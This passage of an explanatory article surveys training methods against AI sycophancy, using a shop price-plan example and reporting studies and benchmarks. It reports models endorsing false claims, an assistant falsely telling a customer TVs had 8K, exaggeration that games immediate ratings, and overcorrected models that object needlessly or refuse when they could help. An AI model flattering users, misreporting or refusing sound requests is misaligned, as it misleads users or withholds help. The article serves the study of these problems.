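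Political answers also shifted, in a way that users would find harder to spot, since an explanation can favor their views without explicitly agreeing with them. The students compared explanations of policy questions written with and without their history. When a model had guessed their politics correctly, they rated its explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale, though nobody had asked for a slant.

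Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting the profile when a question calls for factual correction. That would be easy to justify for the price plan. A note that the owner has run the shop for 20 years and is proud of its pricing could help an assistant choose its words, but it doesn't change what a $120 coat costs after a 20% cut.

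## What to train on instead of immediate approval

When the shop owner gives the polished price plan a thumbs-up, the AI company learns that the owner liked the reply, but not whether the plan will work. The company could instead ask someone else to judge the reply, wait for the results of the January sale, reduce the reward when the assistant endorses a mistake, or use an automated judge. Developers have used some of these methods on their largest models, while others have only been proposed.

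### Better-informed raters and rebalanced data

A rater with no stake in the plan has no pride to protect, but may still accept the arithmetic without checking it. Suppose 40% of raters notice the mistake. If they choose the correcting reply 90% of the time and the rest choose it 30% of the time, it wins 54% of comparisons. If the company attaches the note "$100 becomes $120, then $96", every rater knows about the mistake and the correcting reply wins 90%. The reward gap in favour of correction grows from 0.16 to 2.20. The drawback is that somebody has to check each plan before the raters see it.

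Experts can supply knowledge that doesn't fit in a note. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes work with more than 90 physicians on written criteria for judging long conversations. For an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts. According to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common.

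That is a large change in a widely used model. But the update dealt with people in distress and also taught ChatGPT to guide them towards human support, so the figures don't show how much less it agreed with users. Experts can read only a tiny share of conversations, so their influence depends on how well other graders apply their criteria.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose recruiting more representative annotators, then auditing the data before training. Developers would label each comparison by whether the user's claim was valid, how open the user seemed to criticism and what the claim was about, then give some groups of comparisons more weight. In the earlier example of a crude reward model that detects agreement but not truth, agreement won 65% of comparisons about true claims and 40% of those about false ones. If the developer raises the weight of false claims from 20% of the data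 to 60%, agreement wins exactly half the time (0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40%) and the model no longer rewards it.

This works only because the raters in the example favoured correction when the claim was false. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, so giving those votes more weight would strengthen the preference for agreement. The developer would instead have to reweight votes within that group. If the votes lean 55–45 towards agreement, counting each vote for an agreeing reply as 45/55, or 0.82, of a vote removes the 0.20 reward gap. Both methods require someone to label the claims first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched expert judgements of whether a reply agreed inappropriately on 92.9% of 99 held-out cases, but reweighting could magnify the remaining errors. Nobody appears to have trained a model on data rebalanced in this way.

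Another idea is to keep the poor feedback but tell the model that it is poor. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) attaches a plain-language description of the feedback's quality to each training example. After training, the developer tells the model that a reliable monitor is evaluating it. One of the paper's test settings uses feedback that rewards agreement with the user. For the price plan, the training label might describe a rater who didn't check the sums, and the later instruction might describe an accountant who will. The risk is that the model learns to be accurate only when the prompt indicates a careful check, and otherwise goes back to agreeing with the user.

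### Ratings after the consequences

The owner would give a more accurate rating in February than in November, provided they had found the mistake by then. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait by simulating the consequences. A user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a separate model predicts what would happen next, and the evaluator sees that prediction before rating the conversation.

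A rating given right after a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen, and an assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating. It gains nothing by exaggerating if the rating is based on an outcome from a simulation that doesn't use what the assistant told the user. Liang and colleagues show that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

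The researchers trained models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model played the customer, simulated the outcome and supplied the ratings. When the ratings came immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' actual benefit fell. In one case, an assistant trained this way told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the sets had 8K resolution, when none did. The version trained on hindsight ratings, given after the simulated outcome, said that none of the sets qualified.

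Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained assistants and rate it out of 5 twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. The benefit score is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | Benefit score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
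| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings could not distinguish an assistant that most people came to regret using from one that served them fairly well.

However, these customers began with no opinion about the products, so the experiment tested whether an assistant misleads people rather than whether it corrects them. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5%, the one trained on immediate ratings 70.0%, and the one trained on hindsight ratings 66.7%. Hindsight training has reduced false claims much more clearly than it has reduced agreement.

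For the price plan, the simulator would calculate the January takings and show the owner the $2,000 shortfall before asking for a rating. If the simulator also treated plus 20% and minus 20% as cancelling out, it would show no shortfall, and the assistant would have no incentive either to mislead the owner or to correct the plan. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss long-term consequences.

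Training on real outcomes avoids the simulator's mistakes, but real outcomes are noisy. Suppose shops' January takings vary for reasons unrelated to the plan, with a standard deviation of $5,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a $2,000 loss, the company would need accounts from about 100 shops whose assistant corrected the plan and another 100 whose assistant didn't. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models optimised for users' well-being, notes that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and that these outcomes are hard to turn into frequent training feedback.

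The timing of users' clicks within a conversation can also distort the signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a team improving chat models in production. The team found that users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. Models trained to predict these clicks learned both patterns, and the team used their predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies, not as direct rewards.

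After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it did not describe the method or publish results. Nobody appears to have tested hindsight training on a leading commercial model.

### An agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues keep the human ratings and correct the reward that comes out of them. They look for the trained model closest to the one that ordinary training would produce, on the condition that it agrees with false claims no more often than the starting model did. Closeness again means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is to subtract an agreement penalty, λ, whenever a reply endorses a false claim:

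corrected reward = reward − λ × A × F

A is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and F is 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it isn't. The smallest penalty that meets the condition is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

where m₁ and m₀ are, as before, the average weights, e^(β × reward), of agreeing and correcting replies. Without a penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. The penalty multiplies them by e^(−βλ), and this value of λ makes the two cancel. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training doesn't increase agreement and the penalty is zero.

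In the hypothetical example where raters favour agreement 55–45, every agreeing reply scores 0.20 higher than every correcting one. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then e^(0.20β), so the penalty equals the reward gap of 0.20 at any optimisation strength. The table shows results at β = 5 for a model that agreed with the false claim half the time before training.

| Agreement penalty | Agreement with the false claim after training |
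|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.10 | 62% |
| 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 27% |

A penalty of 0.20 stops training from making the model more sycophantic, but the model still agrees half the time. Reducing agreement further requires a larger penalty. Any such penalty is the same for every agreeing reply, so training still favours the clearer of two agreeing replies and the clearer of two corrections. Shapira and colleagues call the penalty a minimal correction because the model keeps everything else it learned from the ratings.

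When rewards vary from reply to reply, the right penalty depends on β. In the earlier example, corrections usually score higher, but a few very persuasive agreeing replies score highest. No penalty is needed there at β = 1, but at β = 5 the penalty has to be 0.40. A developer who looked only at average rewards would have set it to zero.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one penalty for all false claims, just large enough to keep average agreement from rising. However, agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. In the earlier mix of prompts, rewards favour agreement on the 35% where the model is least certain and favour correction on the rest. At β = 5, a single penalty of about 0.14 keeps average agreement at 21%, but agreement rises from 50% to 58% on the uncertain prompts and falls from 5% to about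 1% on the rest.

The exact penalty remains a theoretical result, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar correction in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used about 400 labelled examples to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to recognise sycophantic replies. Their first examples came from survey questions without right answers, and a probe trained only on these learned to mark down all agreement. They then added film reviews to teach the probe that agreeing with a correct user is fine.

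They subtracted the probe's score from the reward and used the result to pick the best of up to 32 replies to people asking for feedback on a poem. Some users said they liked the poem and others said they disliked it. Choosing from more replies made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely under the ordinary reward from UltraRM, a public reward model, but less closely under the corrected reward. Another reward model, Starling-RM, already reduced this sycophancy without correction, and subtracting the probe's score reduced it further.

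This evidence is encouraging but limited. Papadatos and Freedman selected among finished replies and did not train a model against the probe. They acknowledge that probes can be brittle, and they left the effect on general performance to future work. Some of the probe's training examples were requests for feedback on poems, much like the test.

### Detecting silent agreement

Applying any such penalty requires identifying which claims are false and which replies endorse them. The polished price plan doesn't contain the words "you're right", so a detector for explicit agreement would not flag it.

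Training would then make the kind of agreement the detector misses more common. Suppose a detector catches four in five agreeing replies and misses the rest, which endorse the mistake only by implication. With the reward gap and penalty both at 0.20, a model that started at 50% agreement agrees 57% of the time at β = 5 and 69% at β = 10. At β = 10, the detector misses about two-thirds of that agreement. Explicit agreement has fallen, so the developer's measurements would show an improvement.

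People find these judgements difficult too. In a small trial by Li and colleagues, three annotators labelled 48 conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.72 on whether the reply had sacrificed accuracy or other standards of evidence, but only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue at all. Jain and colleagues had people judge whether replies hinted that the user had done something wrong, and pairs of judges agreed 75.2% of the time on average. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict 81.5% of the time, so an automated detector may be about as good as a person here, but neither is reliable enough to optimise against heavily.

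Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, train a model to resist pressure from users without labelling opinions as true or false. They give the model some evidence and record its answer when the user expresses no view. They then add a user who claims authority and insists on a particular opinion, and reward the model for staying close to its earlier answer. Each question comes with two opposing sets of evidence, so a model can't earn the full reward by always giving the same answer. Other parts of the reward favour following the evidence, taking a clear position and, in mathematics and physics, being correct. A final part penalises hedging and echoing the user.

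The method reduced sycophancy in all five small open models trained with it. In Mistral 7B, for example, the average score for contradiction between answers given under light and heavy pressure fell from 0.081 to 0.049 on opinion questions. Sycophancy also fell by up to 17 percentage points on a separate test in which users suggested a wrong answer without claiming authority. Without safeguards, however, training produced short, evasive replies of fewer than 60 tokens, or roughly 45 words.

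An answer given without pressure isn't always a good standard. If the model would have missed the 4% even without pressure, this method rewards it for continuing to miss the 4%. The penalty for echoing the user also applies when the evidence supports the user, so the other parts of the reward have to outweigh the penalty in those cases.

### AI judges and checkable answers

An AI judge has no plan of its own to defend and can check every sum, but its judgments depend heavily on the criteria it receives. The experiment in which Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B shows how apparently harmless criteria, or rubrics, can lead a judge to favour sycophantic replies. They had searched for 20 values that would have this effect among 3,602 that other researchers had identified in real conversations with AI.

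The supportiveness rubric, for example, rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". Under the user-centricity rubric, the judge had to favour replies that treat users as the authority on their own situation.

After 1,000 steps of training on prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, the rate of inappropriate agreement differed by 2.95 points between copies trained with rubrics that emphasised a value and copies trained with rubrics that suppressed it. A copy trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, which was closer to the rate for suppressed rubrics, so emphasising values accounted for most of the gap. Supportiveness had the largest gap, followed by narrative integrity (4.66 points) and social harmony (3.97).

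The experiment used one small model and values picked to produce the effect, so it doesn't show how often commercial rubrics have the same effect. But it suggests that removing words such as "supportive" would achieve little by itself, since the copies trained on the opposite values still agreed inappropriately in more than a third of their replies. A rubric probably has to state what a good reply does when the user is wrong.

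Anthropic has used written criteria on much larger models. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of personal guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. Across all the guidance conversations, the rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic wrote artificial relationship problems based on the ways people push back, had the model write two replies to each, and had another instance of Claude grade the replies against its constitution.

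Anthropic tested the resulting models by continuing real conversations in which earlier versions had already been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it improved on other personal topics too. Many things changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not attribute the whole improvement to the new training data. Another Claude model graded the results. If that grader and the judge used in training both classify tactful endorsements as balanced answers, the measured rate of sycophancy can fall while users receive much the same advice.

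OpenAI did not explain how it produced the sycophancy score it used as a reward for GPT-5, so outsiders can't tell which forms of agreement the score detects. GPT-5's reasoning model scored 0.040 on OpenAI's test, slightly better than the main chat model.

Training depends less on a judge's opinion when answers can be checked. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks it could not complete because a tool was broken or information was missing, and rewarded it for admitting this. In a test that removed the images from questions about charts, the older o3 model answered deceptively 87% of the time and the new model 9%. Although the training resembled the test, the result shows that a developer can reward unwelcome news when the developer already knows the truth.

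A company could do the same with price plans by generating thousands of them with random percentages, calculating the final prices, and rewarding replies that point out when a plan's stated result is wrong. Some of the plans would have to be correct, or the model would learn to object to all of them. Because the company planted the mistakes, it would have the truth labels that the agreement penalty requires. However, it could plant only the kinds of mistake it had thought of.

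### The price plan and a missed wedding

Personal conflicts are harder. Suppose a man skipped his sister's wedding because she hadn't invited his partner. He writes that he was right to stay away and wants help telling her so. Reasonable people disagree about whether he was right, and the assistant has heard only his side.

| Training signal | Price plan | Missed wedding | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
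| Informed or expert raters | A note about the sum settles it | Raters can spot the missing side but may disagree about who was right | Expert input on ChatGPT's default model |
| Data reweighted by truth | Helps if auditors label the claim false | No true or false label to use | Proposal only |
| Hindsight ratings | A simulation can show the lost $2,000 | A simulation has to guess how the sister will react | Models with 7–8 billion parameters |
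| Agreement penalty | Works if the detector notices silent agreement | Does not apply, since the claim isn't false | Theory, plus a probe used to select replies |
| Comparison with an answer given without pressure | Works if the model can find the mistake | Reduces the effect of his insistence, but not of his one-sided account | Small open models |
| AI judge with written criteria | Works if the criteria require checking the sums | Depends on the company's view of good advice | Claude Opus 4.7; GPT-5 used a sycophancy score |
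| Checkable answers | Best fit | Nothing to check | GPT-5, for admitting that a task is impossible |

For the price plan, a company hardly needs human approval, because a calculator can supply the reward. No signal in the table can determine whether the man was right to stay away, but a company can still reward a reply that acknowledges his hurt, points out what his sister might say, and leaves the verdict to him. OpenAI and Anthropic both lean toward this kind of reply. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help people think through a possible break-up without deciding for them, and Anthropic doesn't want Claude to give overconfident verdicts after hearing one side.

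Ratings from people who disagree with one another could teach a model to write such balanced replies. Suppose half the raters side with the man and half with his sister. Raters choose a balanced reply over a verdict 40% of the time if they like the verdict and 95% of the time if they don't. The balanced reply then wins 67.5% of comparisons against either verdict, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.73. If the starting model sides with the man 90% of the time and gives a balanced reply 10% of the time, training at β = 5 raises the share of balanced replies to 81%. If all the raters side with the man, as he does himself, the same training cuts that share to about 1%.

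## Rewarding warranted contradiction without producing contrarian models

Li and colleagues propose that training should reward truthful disagreement when it is warranted. A developer who rewards disagreement whether or not it is warranted is likely to produce a contrarian model. Many tests of sycophancy count only an assistant's failures to challenge false claims, not its objections to sound ones.

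Suppose 1,000 users each make one claim, and 150 of the claims are false. The table compares two hypothetical assistants.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to false claims | 50% | 90% |
| Objects to true claims | 2% | 20% |
| Warranted objections | 75 | 135 |
| Unwarranted objections | 17 | 170 |
| False claims left unchallenged | 75 | 15 |
| Share of objections that are mistaken | 18% | 56% |

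On a test containing only the false claims, Model A would score 50%, Model B would score 90%, and a model that objected to everything would score 100%. In ordinary use, however, true claims far outnumber false ones, so Model B makes more bad objections than good ones. Its users would have good reason to start ignoring its objections, and they would then miss the 135 that were warranted.

### When to object

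Let q be the probability that a claim is false, given what the assistant knows. Let a be the cost of a needless objection and b the cost of a missed one. Objecting has an expected cost of (1 − q)a, because the objection is needless only if the claim is true. Staying quiet has an expected cost of qb. Objecting is therefore cheaper when

qb > (1 − q)a, which is the same as q > a/(a + b)

If the two errors are equally costly, the assistant should object whenever the claim is more likely false than true. Higher stakes usually raise b, which lowers the threshold for objecting. The costs in this table are made up.

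| Claim | Cost of a needless objection | Cost of a missed objection | Object if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year a film came out, mentioned in passing | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| A minor detail in a cover letter | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The sums in the price plan | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| The dose of a medicine | 1 | 99 | 1% |

Model B misses 60 fewer false claims than Model A but makes 153 more needless objections, so by this standard it is the better assistant if a missed false claim does more than 2.55 times as much harm as a needless objection. That is plausible for medicine and very unlikely for film trivia, so an assistant with the same threshold for objecting in both would object too rarely to claims about doses or too often to claims about films.

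A developer can build the rule into the reward by adding b for each warranted objection, subtracting a for each unwarranted one, and giving nothing for silence. The expected reward for objecting is then qb − (1 − q)a, which is positive only when q is above the threshold. If the developer doesn't penalise unwarranted objections, a is zero, and the model maximises its reward by objecting to every claim that has any chance of being false.

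All of this depends on a good estimate of q. An assistant can check the sums in the price plan and become almost certain whether they are right. It can't be that certain about its warning that the November rise will drive away regular customers, so a and b matter much more there.

### Tests with and without sound claims

BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, has 100 questions that use real professional terms in meaningless ways. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted such questions at least half the time until late 2025. Arena, an evaluation site, published results in 2026 in which the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 48%. Gostev's project page, *BullshitBench v2*, added the chat version of GPT-5.5 in May 2026. That model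 clearly rejected 34 of the questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question, sensible or not, would score 100%. The high scores show that some models can recognise nonsense, but not that they accept sensible questions.

The scoring also favours refusing to engage. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, a pseudonymous analysis of 8,000 responses, points out that a model gets zero if it notices the problem but still mostly answers the question. About 6% of the zero-scored responses contained explicit signs that the model had noticed. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then built a scoring system for it. A low score seems fair there, since the user ends up with a measure of something that doesn't exist. But a developer who trained a model on this score might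 teach it to refuse when it could have corrected the user and helped.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test of 14 models has a similar gap. All its claims are invalid, contested or unverifiable, and its main measure doesn't count unwarranted objections. A model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score of 0%, so the test can't show whether the Claude models with very low scores have good judgement or object too much.

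*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) pairs sound requests for recommendations of films, books, news and other products with nearly identical but flawed ones. In one flawed request, a user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list type size. The 11 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught 49.45% of flawed requests and wrongly challenged only 0.55% of sound ones. At those rates, the 1,000 claims in the example would produce 74 warranted objections and 5 unwarranted ones. That is close to Model A, with even fewer needless objections, so the models could reasonably object more often on this task. But many of the flaws were missing information, which users may not mind hearing about, so the models might behave differently when a user is attached to a false belief.

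Methods designed to catch false assumptions can behave much more like Model B. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared such methods on four sets of questions, some with false assumptions and some without. The methods that caught more false assumptions also tended to reject more true ones. Wang and colleagues traced this to the fact-checking step, in which models tend to reject whatever they can't prove.

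Even Gemini 3 Flash with web search had this problem. On questions built from the Wikidata database, its fact-checking step rejected 94% of false assumptions but also 24% of true ones. At those rates, the example would produce 141 warranted objections and 201 unwarranted ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 69% of the true assumptions.

Wang and colleagues also labelled 100 real questions that people had asked a chatbot, and found false assumptions in about 13%. When they weighted the scores by that rate, simply answering the question scored best. But with a sample of only 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. The weighting also treats missing a false belief and making a needless correction as equally serious, which is doubtful for cancer, where a missed false belief could harm a patient far more.

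Including true claims in a test is not enough if they are easy to recognise as true. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) examined a classifier meant to spot faulty arguments. It wrongly flagged 16.6% of the valid arguments in a standard benchmark, but 56.6% of valid arguments that followed the same patterns of reasoning as the fallacies. The second figure is based on only 53 arguments, but the gap is large. A good control for the price plan is the correct version, which has a cut of one sixth.

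The false claims in a test also need to resemble the ones that users make. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, found that models are less likely to question an unsupported claim if they can use it to complete the task. If a user asks how many settlements the Normans controlled, a model will point out that the passage it was given doesn't say. But if the user states that there were 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each and asks for the total population, it answers 4,800. Four fairly small models flagged unsupported claims 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the claims were usable in this way.

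The false statement in the price plan is usable in this way because the assistant can polish the text around it. Madiraju acknowledges that accepting such a premise can be reasonable, since people often ask "what if" questions, but the shop owner isn't asking one. A test that only leaves out necessary facts would not show whether an assistant would catch the 4%.

### Overcorrection after training against sycophancy

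Several experiments have found that training a model to resist false claims also makes it reject true ones. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* tested how often models accept the right answer when an unsure user suggests it. Models trained to imitate non-sycophantic replies accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections, while models trained with the paper's own method, which rewards good reasoning, accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.

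Rejecting a guess from someone who is unsure can be reasonable, even if the guess turns out to be right. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran a clearer test of models by giving them evidence. When a model's first answer was wrong, it received a note with supporting material, such as a Wikipedia extract. When the first answer was right, the user questioned it without offering any evidence. A good model should change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second.

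Ma and colleagues trained Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model to keep its answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the model abandoned right answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also used the evidence to correct wrong answers 53.7 points less often. The trade-off did not appear on questions about less well-known people and things, where the same kind of training reduced unjustified changes by 41.9 points and increased justified ones by 9.6.

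Larger models may face a similar trade-off. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models multiple-choice questions and a suggested answer that differed from the model's own. Half the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus looks far less sycophantic. But Opus also adopted only 27% of suggestions from sources described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

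Since half the suggestions were right, Opus must have rejected at least 46% of the correct answers from reliable sources. A test that measured only resistance to users would have missed this. The comparison doesn't show why Opus rejected so many, and training against sycophancy is only one possible cause. However, when the researchers added instructions not to be swayed by the user, models also accepted answers from reliable sources less often, although the instructions didn't mention those sources.

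Such instructions are also an unreliable way to reduce sycophancy. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested an instruction not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. It helped some models, including Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, but had little effect on others and made a few worse.

Users' complaints are weaker evidence of overcorrection than these tests. Customers who called GPT-5 cold were mostly objecting to its manner, and in Naveed and Fain's experiment, people rated an assistant low on respect even though it had been instructed to be respectful. A complaint that an assistant has become argumentative may come from a user it wrongly contradicted or one it rightly corrected, so the developer has to check who was right before retraining the assistant.

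### Training on both errors

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models both to keep right answers and to give up wrong ones. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. The researchers paired replies to the same message when their answers differed, and used the scores to decide which one the model should prefer. Pairs that rewarded holding firm were more common, so the researchers removed some to balance the data.

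The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model trained on these debates. In half the test conversations, the model's existing answer was right and the other speaker's was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true.

| Training | Right answer kept | Correction accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
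| Only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist almost destroyed the model's ability to accept corrections, while balanced training improved both skills. When the untrained model was asked "Are you sure?" after it answered, its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The model trained only to resist had stable but low accuracy, at 43.9% before the question and 43.5% after, and in some training runs it had learned to refuse to answer. With balanced training, accuracy was 73.2% before and 73.4% after.

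In a smaller model with balanced training, whether the model switched answers depended mainly on how probable it considered each one, not on how confident the speakers sounded. This resembles the threshold rule, in which the assistant decides based on how likely the claim is to be false. But these were trivia questions and the speakers were other models, so a person defending their own business plan might be harder to handle.

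Ma and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They also trained four models on both skills together, using four sets of questions, and the trade-off remained in 7 of the 16 combinations. They found that many of the same internal components were involved in giving in to pressure and in responding to evidence, which may explain why it is hard to change one without the other.

Both methods need to know the right answer, so neither can settle a disagreement about values. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, compare the model with its own estimates instead. For example, they ask it how likely it is that an action is immoral, how likely some new piece of evidence would be if the action were immoral or not, and how likely it is that the action is immoral given the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the answer to the last question that would be consistent with the others:

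P\*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)P(not X)]

Here X is the judgement and E is the evidence. The researchers then ask again after mentioning that some other person believes X, and once more after the user says so. An opinion can be evidence, so some movement towards it may be reasonable. The extra movement when the opinion is the user's own is a better sign of sycophancy. In GPT-4o mini, about four-fifths of the total shift appeared when the opinion came from somebody else, so a test that counted the whole shift might greatly overstate the model's sycophancy. (Some of that shift may still be sycophantic, because mentioning one person's view can hint at the user's.)

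Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on answers that were more consistent with Bayes' rule. Before training, hearing an opinion from the user rather than from somebody else multiplied the model's odds by about 3.2. After training, the multiplier was 1.1 or 1.5, depending on the method. But the method that reached 1.1 also made the model much more responsive to other people's opinions, so its total shift fell by only a third. Even a model that updates perfectly can still be wrong if its initial estimate was bad.

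### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI has long wanted its models to object sometimes. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which says an assistant may "politely push back" if a request runs counter to the user's best interests. The October 2026 revision contains much less detailed guidance on style and leaves more to the model's judgement. It is founded on faithfulness to human intent and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value. Its five values also include honesty and human agency.

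For the price plan, these values favour mentioning the 4%, polishing the text as asked and leaving the decision to the owner. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a reason for models to carry out instructions the company might disagree with, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about a mistake.

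Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is more explicit about unwelcome facts. As quoted in the BullshitBench critique, it says Claude should be honest even when "it's not what they want to hear" and should volunteer useful information that the user didn't ask for. It treats deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as a violation of honesty, and says Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". An assistant that silently polishes the price plan fails that standard, even if it is polite.

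Neither company relies mainly on a rule such as "always correct false claims". Anthropic argues in its announcement of the constitution that rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. For example, a novelist might ask for help with a scene where a shopkeeper gets this same sum wrong. A model trained on thousands of faulty price plans might correct the shopkeeper, whereas one that had learned why corrections help people would leave the mistake in.

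*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) offers indirect evidence for teaching models the reasons for contradicting people. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of well-behaved AI systems also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. If the same is true of disagreement, explaining to a model why and when to contradict people may work better than training it on examples. But the experiments didn't measure how often models corrected users or objected to sound claims, so this remains untested.

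### Delivering the disagreement

An assistant that objects briefly can raise more of its doubts without becoming a nuisance, because a needless objection then does less harm. Suppose a missed mistake in a plan does 4 units of harm. If the assistant refuses to help until the owner fixes the plan, and the plan was fine, the refusal does 6 units of harm. The assistant should then object only if the probability of a mistake is above 6/(6 + 4), or 60%. If it instead adds one sentence and carries on, a needless objection might do only 1 unit of harm, and the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

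For the price plan, the assistant could write that $120 less 20% is $96, so getting back to $100 would take a cut of one sixth. It could then return the polished text with the mistaken sentence marked. Showing the calculation makes it easier for users to accept the objection if it is correct and dismiss it if it is wrong.

If the owner only insists that the two percentages cancel out, the assistant has no new reason to change its answer. It can say that it still gets $96 and continue with the work, since repeating the objection in every reply would burden the owner without adding evidence. But if the owner explains that the January cut is 20% of the original price, the new price is $120 − $20 = $100, and the assistant should withdraw the objection. It could then suggest clearer wording, because customers might misread the plan the same way.

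The assistant should be less insistent when it warns about regular customers, because it doesn't know the shop. It could ask whether the owner has raised prices before and how customers reacted. If the owner has already considered the risk, the assistant can drop the subject and polish the plan.
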